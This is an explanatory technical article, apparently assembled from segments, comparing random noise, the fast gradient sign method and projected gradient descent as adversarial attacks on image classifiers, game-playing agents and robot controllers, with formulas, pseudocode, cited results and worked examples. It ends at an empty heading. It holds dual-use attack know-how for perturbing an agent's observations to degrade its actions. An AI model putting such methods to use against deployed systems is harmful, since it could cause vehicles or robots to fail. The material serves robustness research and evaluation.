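# Random noise, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as attacks on neural agents

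## What are the three attacks?

A neural network can respond wrongly to an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Computer scientists call such inputs adversarial examples and have developed many ways to produce them since 2013. Three of these methods are common benchmarks. Random noise changes the input without using the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the network's weights to calculate once which direction to move each input value to increase the network's error, then moves every value in its direction by the full permitted amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind, recalculating the directions before each one.

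### The target

A neural agent, in the broad sense, is a network that turns an observation into a decision. An image classifier turns a photograph into a label. A game-playing agent receives the last few frames of the screen and picks one of a few actions. A robot controller receives joint angles and speeds and outputs continuous commands, such as torques. For games and robots, researchers call the mapping from observation to action a policy, and they call the total reward the agent collects in an episode its return.

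An attacker gets one chance per image against a classifier, but can alter what a game-playing agent or a robot observes at every time step, and a bad action now leads to a worse position later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the usual formal description of this situation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step the true state of the world is s, and the agent acts on a falsified state drawn from a permitted set B(s), but the next state follows from s and the agent's action. In their example, a wrong GPS reading doesn't change where a car is, but makes it steer into a wall. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a perturbation (the change δ that the attacker adds to the input) therefore affects the rest of the episode only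 if it changes the agent's decision at that step.

FGSM and PGD both need gradients, which an attacker can compute exactly only with full knowledge of the network's weights (a white-box attack). An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one (a transfer attack). Random noise doesn't use gradients, so it requires neither the weights nor a substitute network.

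### Budgets and norms

Unlimited attacks are uninteresting. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that anyone who may move each pixel by more than half its range can paint the whole image a uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. Studies therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use, and measure it in a norm. Two norms matter most:

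- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single input value.
- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001 lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.001. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.0039 apart, so this change is roughly a quarter of one level and disappears when the image is stored in 8 bits. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that FGSM with this budget often cut a game-playing agent's return by half or more. Their attacker changes the network's input values directly, without saving them to an ordinary image file, which would erase the perturbation.

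A value of ε means little unless the scale of the input is also stated. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale.

A perturbation budget also means little without the norm. Huang and colleagues fed their agents four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. Changing every value by 0.001 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.001 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168. They gave their ℓ2 attacker exactly that length, but the two budgets aren't quite equal. Every perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ budget also satisfies this ℓ2 budget, but the ℓ2 attacker can also concentrate the entire change on a few pixels.

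### Random noise

The random-noise attack comes in several versions, all of which treat each input value independently:

- Uniform: δᵢ ~ U(−ε, ε)
- Random-sign: δᵢ = +ε or −ε, each with probability ½
- Gaussian: δᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

```
noise(x, ε):
    for each input value i:
        δ[i] = random number between −ε and ε
               # random-sign version: toss a coin for +ε or −ε
    return clip(x + δ) to the valid input range
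```

Researchers have mostly used noise as a control, to show that an attack works because of its direction and not just its size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, credit the original comparison to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger. Researchers now use the same control when attacking agents. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the uniform version with clipping, and Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, a study of attacks on teams of agents, use random signs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead samples a random direction for the whole perturbation, which suits an ℓ2 budget better.

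The type of noise affects how strong the control is. Uniform noise rarely reaches the edge of the budget, and its typical ℓ2 length is only about 58% of the maximum that the ℓ∞ budget allows. Random-sign noise is the cleaner control because it moves every value by exactly ε, as FGSM normally does, so the two differ only in the signs of the changes.

### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with an expensive optimisation procedure, too slow for use inside a training loop, and the three authors wanted something cheap. Write J(θ, x, y) for the network's loss, a number that grows as its output on input x moves away from the label y, with θ standing for the weights. The attack is a single formula:

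δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each input value, and the entry's sign indicates whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the entries, not their magnitudes.

```
fgsm(x, y, ε):
    g = gradient of J(θ, x, y) with respect to x
    δ = ε · sign(g)
    return clip(x + δ) to the valid input range
```

If the loss were a linear function of the input, no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget could increase it more than the FGSM step. For a real network, the step is only an approximation to the best perturbation. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step under a linear approximation is the gradient scaled to the permitted length, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which preserves the relative magnitudes of its components. Many authors also call this FGSM, although it doesn't use the sign of the gradient.

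The formula leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) shows such perturbations for an agent playing the video game Pong, with patches of unchanged pixels among those that changed by the full ε.

### PGD

Kurakin and colleagues took the obvious next step and applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size, pulling the image back within the budget after each step. They called this the basic iterative method and started it from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget instead, and identified the procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard tool of constrained optimisation. (The attacker climbs the loss. The "descent" is on the loss with its sign reversed.) With xᵗ for the input after t steps and α for the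 step size, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. For an ℓ2 budget it means shrinking δ to length ε whenever it has grown longer.

```
pgd(x, y, ε, α, K):
    δ = random point within the budget     # or zero
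    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of J(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ) to [−ε, ε]             # projection
        δ = clip(x + δ) to the valid input range, minus x
    return x + δ
```

With K = 1, α = ε and a start from zero, this is FGSM.

A description of PGD is incomplete without its settings, which vary considerably. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) uses k steps of size ε/k. So does the default configuration of a current software library for attacking agents, described in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026). *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses steps twice that size. The "reach" in the table below is the number of steps times the step size, which is the furthest any one input value can move.

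| Source | Budget ε | Steps × step size | Reach | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, photographs | 16 (of 255) | 20 × 1 | 1.25 ε | clean image |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 (of 1) | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33 ε | random |
| Mądry and colleagues, small colour photographs | 8 (of 255) | 7 × 2 or 20 × 2 | 1.75 ε or 5 ε | random |
| Fischer and colleagues, Atari games | varies | k × ε/k | ε | clean frame |
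| Mohan and colleagues, landing and driving tasks | varies | 10 × ε/10 | ε | random start optional |
| *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* | 0.2 and 0.3 | 10 × 2ε/10 | 2 ε | random |

If PGD has a reach of exactly ε and starts from the clean input, a value gets to the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign flips, PGD changes the value less than FGSM would have. The limit is more restrictive after a random start, since a value that begins at −ε can get no further than zero. A reach of 2ε lets every value cross the whole permitted interval, which is a good reason to prefer it.

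PGD starts from a random point, so two runs can end in different places. A random restart repeats the attack from a new point and keeps the strongest attack found. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* runs five starts and reports the agents' lowest success rate across them, because a single start can understate the worst case.

### What the attacker tries to raise

Both gradient attacks change the input to increase a loss. For a classifier, this loss is usually the cross-entropy, J = −log p(y | x), which rises as the network assigns less probability to the true label y.

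An agent's observations have no true labels, because nobody has marked the correct move for each frame of a game like Pong. Huang and colleagues, and independently Kos and Song (2017) in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, therefore use as the label a*, the agent's most probable action on the clean observation x. The attacker raises −log π(a* | x + δ), where π gives the policy's probability for each action. This assumes that the agent plays well. If a* is a bad move, the attack may push the agent into a better one.

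A deep Q-network (DQN) needs one more adjustment. It puts out a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the future reward that would follow, and the agent simply takes the largest. A tiny change of input almost never alters which one is largest, so the gradient of that choice is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM has nothing to work with. Huang and colleagues pass the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities:

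p(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

They then apply the cross-entropy as before, and Fischer and colleagues do the same. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, so the agent still chooses the action with the largest Q-value.

Controllers with continuous outputs have no list of actions to assign probabilities to. Here the attacker can raise the distance between the clean command μ(x) and the perturbed one, ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖². Zhang and colleagues named this family the maximal action difference attack. For policies that draw their commands from a Gaussian distribution they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the spread Σ of the commands is fixed, it reduces to

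½ (μ(x + δ) − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x + δ) − μ(x))

so that a deviation counts for more in a command that the policy normally issues with little variation. They also proved a bound: the loss of expected return cannot exceed a constant times the largest change that the attacker can cause in the distribution of actions. The bound runs in one direction only. Small changes of action guarantee small losses, but a large change at a harmless moment may cost nothing.

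The distance between the agent's outputs on the clean and perturbed observations is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. This leaves FGSM with no direction for its single step from the clean observation. PGD avoids the problem by starting from a random perturbation. For FGSM, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* draws a random target command near the agent's own and moves the observation so that the output approaches that target.

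The attacker can also use a critic, a second network that many methods train alongside the policy to estimate an action's return, and look for a δ that makes the agent choose an action with a low estimate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* keeps the critic's own observation clean, so the estimate can fall only if the action gets worse. Guo and colleagues give the critic the perturbed observation too, so the attack may work mostly by distorting the critic's estimate and barely change what the agent does. Perhaps for that reason, they give the action distance a weight of 0.99 and the critic only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues had already warned that the critic left over from training can be a poor guide.

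All these losses are proxies, sometimes poor ones, for the harm that a study measures. Kos and Song observed that the six actions in Pong have only three distinct effects, so an attack can succeed completely as measured by its loss but only switch the agent from one "up" action to the other, which changes nothing on the screen. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which studies safety violations, even includes an attack that maximises the agents' predicted reward.

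### Keeping a comparison fair

To compare the strength of random noise, FGSM and PGD, an experimenter has to keep the trained network, norm, budget and frequency of injection the same, and use the same attack loss for both gradient methods. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) comes close to this design. It sets one ε for each Atari game, runs random noise, FGSM and ten-step PGD at that ε, and repeats the two gradient attacks under several losses, which separates the effect of extra steps from the effect of a better loss.

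Mohan and colleagues report that most groups write their own code and use different attack settings, budgets and metrics. Their library removes much of that variation, but it measures ε in the ℓ∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and in the ℓ2 norm for those with continuous ones. In their lunar-landing task, the observation has eight numbers, so an ℓ∞ attack may reach a Euclidean length of √8 ε, about 2.8ε, while an ℓ2 attack is limited to ε. An agent with continuous actions may therefore seem more robust at the same ε only because it faced a smaller perturbation.

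Attacks on agents can also vary in how often they occur, which isn't an issue with classifiers. Kos and Song perturbed every frame in some runs and every tenth frame in others, and also tried attacking only when the agent expected a reward soon. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), which trains a controller for an electricity network against FGSM and 20-step PGD, sets an attack probability of 0.5 per episode for both. If the two probabilities had differed, the results would have confused the strength of each attack with its frequency.

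Budget mistakes are most common with random noise. An easy one is to compare Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε with FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. A Gaussian has no upper limit, and about 32% of its draws lie more than one standard deviation from zero. On an input of 28,224 values, about 9,000 would exceed the budget, the largest by a factor of about four. The two perturbations have about the same Euclidean length, so the comparison would be defensible under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it makes the noise look stronger than it is, and the experimenter should clip the draws or use one of the bounded versions of noise.

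Kos and Song instead drew their noise from the interval between 0 and β, so it never darkens a pixel and brightens the frame by β/2 on average. The agent therefore receives ordinary noise of up to β/2 in either direction plus a uniform change in brightness, and the score can't show which of the two harmed its performance. They also used far larger values of β (0.02 and 0.05) than of ε (0.001 and 0.005). FGSM did more harm despite its smaller budget, so their ranking of the two attacks probably holds. Their estimate that FGSM is "orders of magnitude" more effective is less reliable, because it compares β with ε as though both measured the same kind of disturbance.

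## Why does a gradient step beat random noise, and why do more steps help?

FGSM does more harm than random noise of the same size because all its small changes push the network's output in one direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. This advantage grows with the number of inputs. PGD does more harm than FGSM because the loss is curved, so the best direction at the clean input may be a poor one by the time the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget.

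### How small changes add up

The gap between noise and FGSM is easiest to calculate for a linear score, w · x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, which has one weight for each of the d inputs. A perturbation δ changes this score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The best choice for each input is +ε if its weight is positive and −ε if its weight is negative, which makes every term in the sum equal to ε|wᵢ|. The gradient of the score is w, so this is exactly the FGSM step, and it moves the score by

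ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Random signs make each term +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability. The total is zero on average, and about half of all draws push the score the wrong way for the attacker. Each term has variance ε²wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the typical movement (one standard deviation) is

ε √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) = ε‖w‖₂

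FGSM's advantage is therefore the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √d and reaches that value when the weights are equal. For an agent that receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, √d is 168. For an observation of 75 numbers it is 8.7, and for one of 11 numbers, about what a simple simulated robot receives, it is 3.3. Uniform noise does worse than random signs by a further factor of √3.

As the number of inputs grows, the chance of a lucky random draw falls even faster than these ratios. With 11 equally weighted inputs, random signs achieve at least half of FGSM's effect about 3% of the time. With 75 inputs, they do so about four times in a million. With 28,224 inputs, their effect would have to be 84 standard deviations above the average, which effectively never happens.

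Goodfellow and colleagues used the FGSM half of this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a model has d inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the step changes the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to d even though no single input moves by more than ε. In their example, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 1.6% to 99% on handwritten 3s and 7s.

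The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shifts each input by 2|w · x|/‖w‖₁ in the direction that counts against the current decision. This reverses the sign of the score and so changes the decision. The required change per input is tiny when ‖w‖₁ is large, as it tends to be when many inputs carry some weight. The textbook adds that the new decision is a mistake only if the correct answer stays the same, so the true boundary between the classes must be further away than the classifier's own.

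Real weights are never all equal. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same ratio for uniform noise and its range. If the classifier uses only one input, the ratio is 1, because changing the other inputs has no effect. If w points in a random direction, the ratio approaches √(2/π) · √d, or about 0.8√d, as d grows. For the stack of game frames, this gives a ratio of 134, compared with 168 for equal weights.

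Under an ℓ2 budget, the advantage over random noise no longer depends on the weights. The best step of length ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₂, while a random step of the same length typically moves it by ε‖w‖₂/√d, so the ratio is always √d. The sign step isn't quite the best one here. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and its signs as ‖g‖₁/(√‖g‖₀ ‖g‖₂), where ‖g‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. This is about 0.8 for a gradient in a random direction, so an attacker who uses signs under an ℓ2 budget loses about a fifth of the possible effect on a linear score. Under an ℓ∞ budget there is no such loss, because the sign step is the best step for a linear score.

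### The √d theorems

Fawzi and co-authors asked a slightly different question: how much larger must random noise be than the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision? Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, answered it for a linear classifier with two classes. They measured the average distance from a data point to the decision boundary, ρ_adv. They then measured ρ_noise, the average length that random noise can reach before more than a share μ of the noisy copies change label. For any μ below 1/12 they proved that

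C₁√d · ρ_adv ≤ ρ_noise ≤ C₂√d · ρ_adv

with C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/μ)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12μ). Both lengths are ℓ2 norms, and the noise has a uniformly random direction. The result doesn't depend on how anyone trained the classifier.

At μ = 1% the constants are 0.31 and 1.07. The paper illustrates the gap with 50 × 50 images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. The two classes also differ in overall brightness, by an amount too small to see, and a linear classifier can separate them perfectly from that difference alone. Shifting every pixel by 0.002 in the right direction, a perturbation of length 0.1, changes the classifier's answer. Random noise must be at least 15 times as long to change it in 1% of draws. For a linear classifier trained on handwritten 4s and 5s, the ratio was 12, well within the bounds for 784 pixels.

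Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the theorem to them and added an intermediate case between noise and a full attack, which they called semi-random noise. Choose m directions at random, then let the attacker search freely for the smallest successful perturbation made up of those directions. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is the worst case. For a linear classifier the required length is about

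√(d/m) × the distance to the boundary

Because of the square root, even a little knowledge of the gradient greatly shortens the perturbation an attacker needs. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum length. With 28,224 inputs, that 1% is 282 directions, and random noise would need roughly 168 times the minimum length. This also helps to explain why a transfer attack can work with the wrong network's gradient. On a linear score, a step with a cosine of only 0.1 to the true gradient has a tenth of the full effect, which is still 17 times the typical effect of a random step of equal length.

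For curved boundaries, the theorem requires a smooth boundary that doesn't bend too sharply. The authors measured bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its tightest point. If this ball has radius R and the distance to the boundary is r, the condition is

r/R ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where ζ₂ depends on m and on the probability with which the result should hold. The √(d/m) rule then survives with slightly looser constants. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, so it permits the sharp corners where three classes meet.

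The condition is mild when m is large but severe for pure noise (m = 1), where R must be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, and ζ₂ makes it stricter still. The linear theorem's bounds are also very wide for a single random direction. With the paper's setting of δ = 0.05 (here a failure probability, not a perturbation), they place the ratio between 0.31√d and 33√d. Much of that width is unavoidable, since a random direction may happen to run almost parallel to the boundary.

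In experiments on four image networks, the average required length stayed within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction down to m = d/100. Visual slices through the boundaries suggested that the curvature condition might hold at m = d/1000. These results support the rule better for semi-random noise than for pure noise, where d/m is larger. Franceschi and colleagues helped to fill this gap with a weaker condition, which requires only that the boundary near the data point fit between two parallel planes. The resulting formula accurately predicted how much random noise a large photograph classifier could tolerate. It also predicted that the classifier would tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, and most photographs kept their label when those values were rounded to 3 bits.

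A more recent theorem removes the need to assume a flat boundary, but applies only to untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with random weights and two classes. They proved that a single gradient step changes the decision with probability at least 0.95. Its ℓ2 length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d when most input values aren't close to zero. Their argument has three parts:

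- The output on the clean input is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which makes it negative. This is the authors' sketch for a path that follows the gradient continuously; the full proof handles the single step. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, a very common activation with a sharp corner at zero, though the authors expect the result to extend to it.

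All these theorems concern a ratio between two perturbations. That ratio could grow as √d because noise becomes less harmful, so the theorems don't show that a network with more inputs is easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether it is by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, but the images violated the assumptions of the leading geometric theories that predict this, so the paper leaves the cause open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to high dimension, but the dimension it proposes depends on the trained network, and different training can reduce it. The number of inputs, by contrast, is the same for a robust network and a fragile one.

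### From errors under noise to the nearest error

The same geometry lets an experimenter use random noise to estimate how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance D from a clean image. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is then μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

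D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In d dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√d. In three dimensions that is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values it is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance, but almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

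Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several image networks, using PGD to search for the nearest error. For most test images, the distance PGD found was close to the prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples can be explained without a strange boundary, because a network that makes even occasional mistakes under heavy noise should be expected to have errors very near the clean image. The prediction can be less accurate for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which puts the nearest such error at 0.246, but PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found a different error at 0.024.

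The formula assumes a flat error boundary. Suppose instead that the network is correct everywhere inside a ball around the clean image and wrong everywhere outside it. If the ball has a radius of about 5.7 in 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 still causes errors roughly 1% of the time, but the nearest error is 5.7 away instead of the 0.23 the formula predicts. Every direction reaches an error at the same distance, so a gradient step has no advantage over a random one.

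Ford and colleagues also gave a version that doesn't assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network has an error rate of μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The ball satisfies this bound too, since typical noisy images lie just inside its surface. The bound applies only to noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the clean one.

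### Why more steps help

On a linear loss, PGD gains nothing over FGSM. The gradient is the same everywhere, so every small step uses the same signs, and PGD arrives at the corner of the budget that FGSM reached in one step (or falls short of it, if its reach is too small). Any advantage for PGD must come from changes in the gradient along the way. To a second approximation, with g for the gradient at the clean input,

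L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. The gradient at the perturbed input is approximately g + Hδ. FGSM uses g alone, while PGD can reverse the change to an input once the sign of its gradient flips.

The linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curved term in proportion to ε², so FGSM should do nearly as well as PGD when the budget is small enough, and PGD's advantage should grow with the budget. This argument fits ReLU networks slightly less neatly because they consist of many flat pieces joined at folds, with no curvature within a piece. The gradient changes only at the folds, so PGD's advantage depends on how much the gradient changes over a distance comparable to ε.

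Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature over such a distance and compared it with the effect of each attack. On an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs, with ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. They then trained the network further on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. Accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, shrinking the gap from about 38 percentage points to 4. The quadratic approximation predicts this smaller gap, but the extra training changed more than curvature, so the comparison doesn't show that lower curvature caused it.

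Other work supports this. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, in a network trained on FGSM examples, accuracy under PGD fell suddenly as curvature rose. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) reports that ten-step PGD came to succeed far more often than a single-step attack during training, and attributes this to an increasingly uneven loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that more linear networks are more robust. The two claims are compatible. A linear loss is enough to give FGSM its large advantage over noise, but if the loss also curves upwards, a smaller perturbation causes a mistake. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss must rise by 1 to cause a mistake. Without curvature, the attacker has to move the input a distance of 1. If the loss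 curves upwards along the gradient with a second derivative of 4, a distance of 0.5 is enough.

Most of PGD's gain comes early. In the ordinary network above, seven steps reduced accuracy to 0.5%, and twenty steps reduced it to 0.2%. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD against small classifiers of clothing images, with a step size of ε/4, and found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

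### A worked example with two inputs

A loss with only two inputs is enough to see how FGSM can go wrong:

L = δ₁ + δ₂ − 3δ₁δ₂, with |δ₁| ≤ 1 and |δ₂| ≤ 1

The clean input has L = 0. Raising either input alone increases the loss, but the last term reduces it when both are raised. The gradient is (1 − 3δ₂, 1 − 3δ₁), which is (1, 1) at the clean input. FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1), where L = −1, which is lower than the loss at the clean input. The maximum is 3, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

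PGD from zero with a step of 0.25 doesn't reach either corner. It moves to (0.25, 0.25) and then to (0.5, 0.5), where both gradient signs turn negative, so it steps back to (0.25, 0.25) and repeats the cycle. The highest loss it reaches is about 0.31. The two inputs stay equal because they start equal and always receive the same change.

A start at (0.2, −0.1) breaks the symmetry:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Gradient signs | L |
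|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.20 | −0.10 | +, + | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | +, − | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +, − | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.35 | +, − | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.60 | +, − | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.85 | +, − | 2.70 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +, − | 3.00 |

After one step, δ₁ has passed 1/3 but δ₂ has not. The gradient for δ₂ then turns negative while the gradient for δ₁ stays positive, so the two inputs move apart until the projection stops them at the maximum.

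A random start can still fail if the two values begin close together, because they can then jump over 1/3 at the same time and enter the same cycle as before. With this step size, about 12% of uniformly random starts fail this way. Three independent starts would all fail only about once in 600 attempts, so random restarts are useful on a curved loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends more restarts for networks that behave less linearly near the input.

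Whether more steps help depends on the budget. If the limit on each input is ε instead of 1, FGSM achieves 2ε − 3ε², and the corner (ε, −ε) gives 3ε². Up to ε = 1/3, FGSM finds the maximum, so PGD can't improve on it. Beyond that point FGSM steps too far, and above ε = 2/3 it lowers the loss.

Random noise beats FGSM on average here. The four corners have losses of −1, 3, 3 and −5, so a random-sign perturbation does better than FGSM half the time, equally well a quarter of the time and worse a quarter of the time. Its average loss is zero, compared with −1 for FGSM. With only two inputs, FGSM has few changes to add up. Even on a linear loss, its advantage over random signs is at most a factor of √2, which moderate curvature can easily outweigh.

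### What PGD can guarantee

PGD usually beats FGSM. An attacker can guarantee that PGD does at least as well on the attack loss, for any network, by including the FGSM point among the candidates and returning the candidate with the highest loss instead of the last one. Adding a random-noise point to the candidates extends the guarantee to that draw of noise.

Ordinary PGD returns its last point and has no such guarantee, as a loss with a single input is enough to demonstrate:

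L = δ − 4δ² + 4δ³, with |δ| ≤ 1

FGSM moves to δ = 1, where L = 1, in one step. PGD with small steps from zero climbs to a minor peak near δ = 1/6, where L is about 0.07, and stays there because the loss falls on both sides. FGSM's single step is large enough to cross the dip beyond that peak. PGD would also reach δ = 1 from a random start above δ = 1/2.

The guarantee also applies only to the quantity that the attacker maximises. For a classifier with more than two classes, a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, for example, one perturbation might leave the true class with a probability of 0.30 and spread the rest evenly, so the answer is still correct and the loss is 1.20. Another might leave the true class with 0.40 but give another class 0.45, so the answer is wrong and the loss is only 0.92. An attacker who keeps the perturbation with the highest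 loss would discard the one that worked. For classifiers, the attacker can easily avoid this by checking the predicted label at every candidate and stopping as soon as it is wrong.

There is no equally simple check for an agent's return. Suppose a driving agent should continue straight, but FGSM makes it turn into a wall while PGD makes it brake gently. PGD may well have the higher attack loss, because the loss measures only how improbable the correct action has become. Once their actions differ, the two attacked agents are in different situations, so a guarantee that compares the two perturbations on the same observation can't be used to compare the episodes. A stronger attack on each observation will often reduce the return more, but this has to be measured.

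### Why the same reasons apply to images, games and robots

These derivations apply to any input that is a list of d numbers, not just pictures, as long as the attack loss has a gradient. The vector w can be the gradient of a class score, of an action's probability or of a motor command. The argument about noise assumes that the loss is roughly linear over the distance ε, and the argument for PGD assumes that it curves somewhat over that distance.

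The consequences depend on the type of output. A classifier or a game-playing agent changes its answer only when one score overtakes another. FGSM may push the score well past that point while noise falls far short, so a √d-fold difference in how far they move the score can leave the network failing almost completely under FGSM and unaffected by noise.

A continuous controller has no such threshold, and every perturbation shifts its command a little. If the command responds almost linearly to the observation, the best perturbation shifts it by ε‖w‖₁ and random signs typically shift it by ε‖w‖₂, as before. But if the attack loss is based on the squared change in command, the ratio between the two is squared. With 11 equally weighted inputs, the best perturbation beats random signs by a factor of about 3.3 in the command and 11 in the loss. A shift in either direction also raises the squared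 loss, so half the random draws no longer fail by pushing the command the wrong way.

A robot's inputs may also have different units, such as radians for joint angles and radians per second for speeds. Unless the designer rescales them, the same ε can be large for one sensor and negligible for another, and one input may dominate the gradient. If one of 11 inputs has ten times the weight of each of the others, FGSM's advantage over random signs drops from a factor of 3.3 to 1.9.

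## What does each attack cost to run?

Random noise takes almost no computation. FGSM takes about as much as the network uses to make three decisions, and PGD takes about that much for each step. Both gradient attacks must also finish computing the perturbation before the agent acts.

### Counting passes

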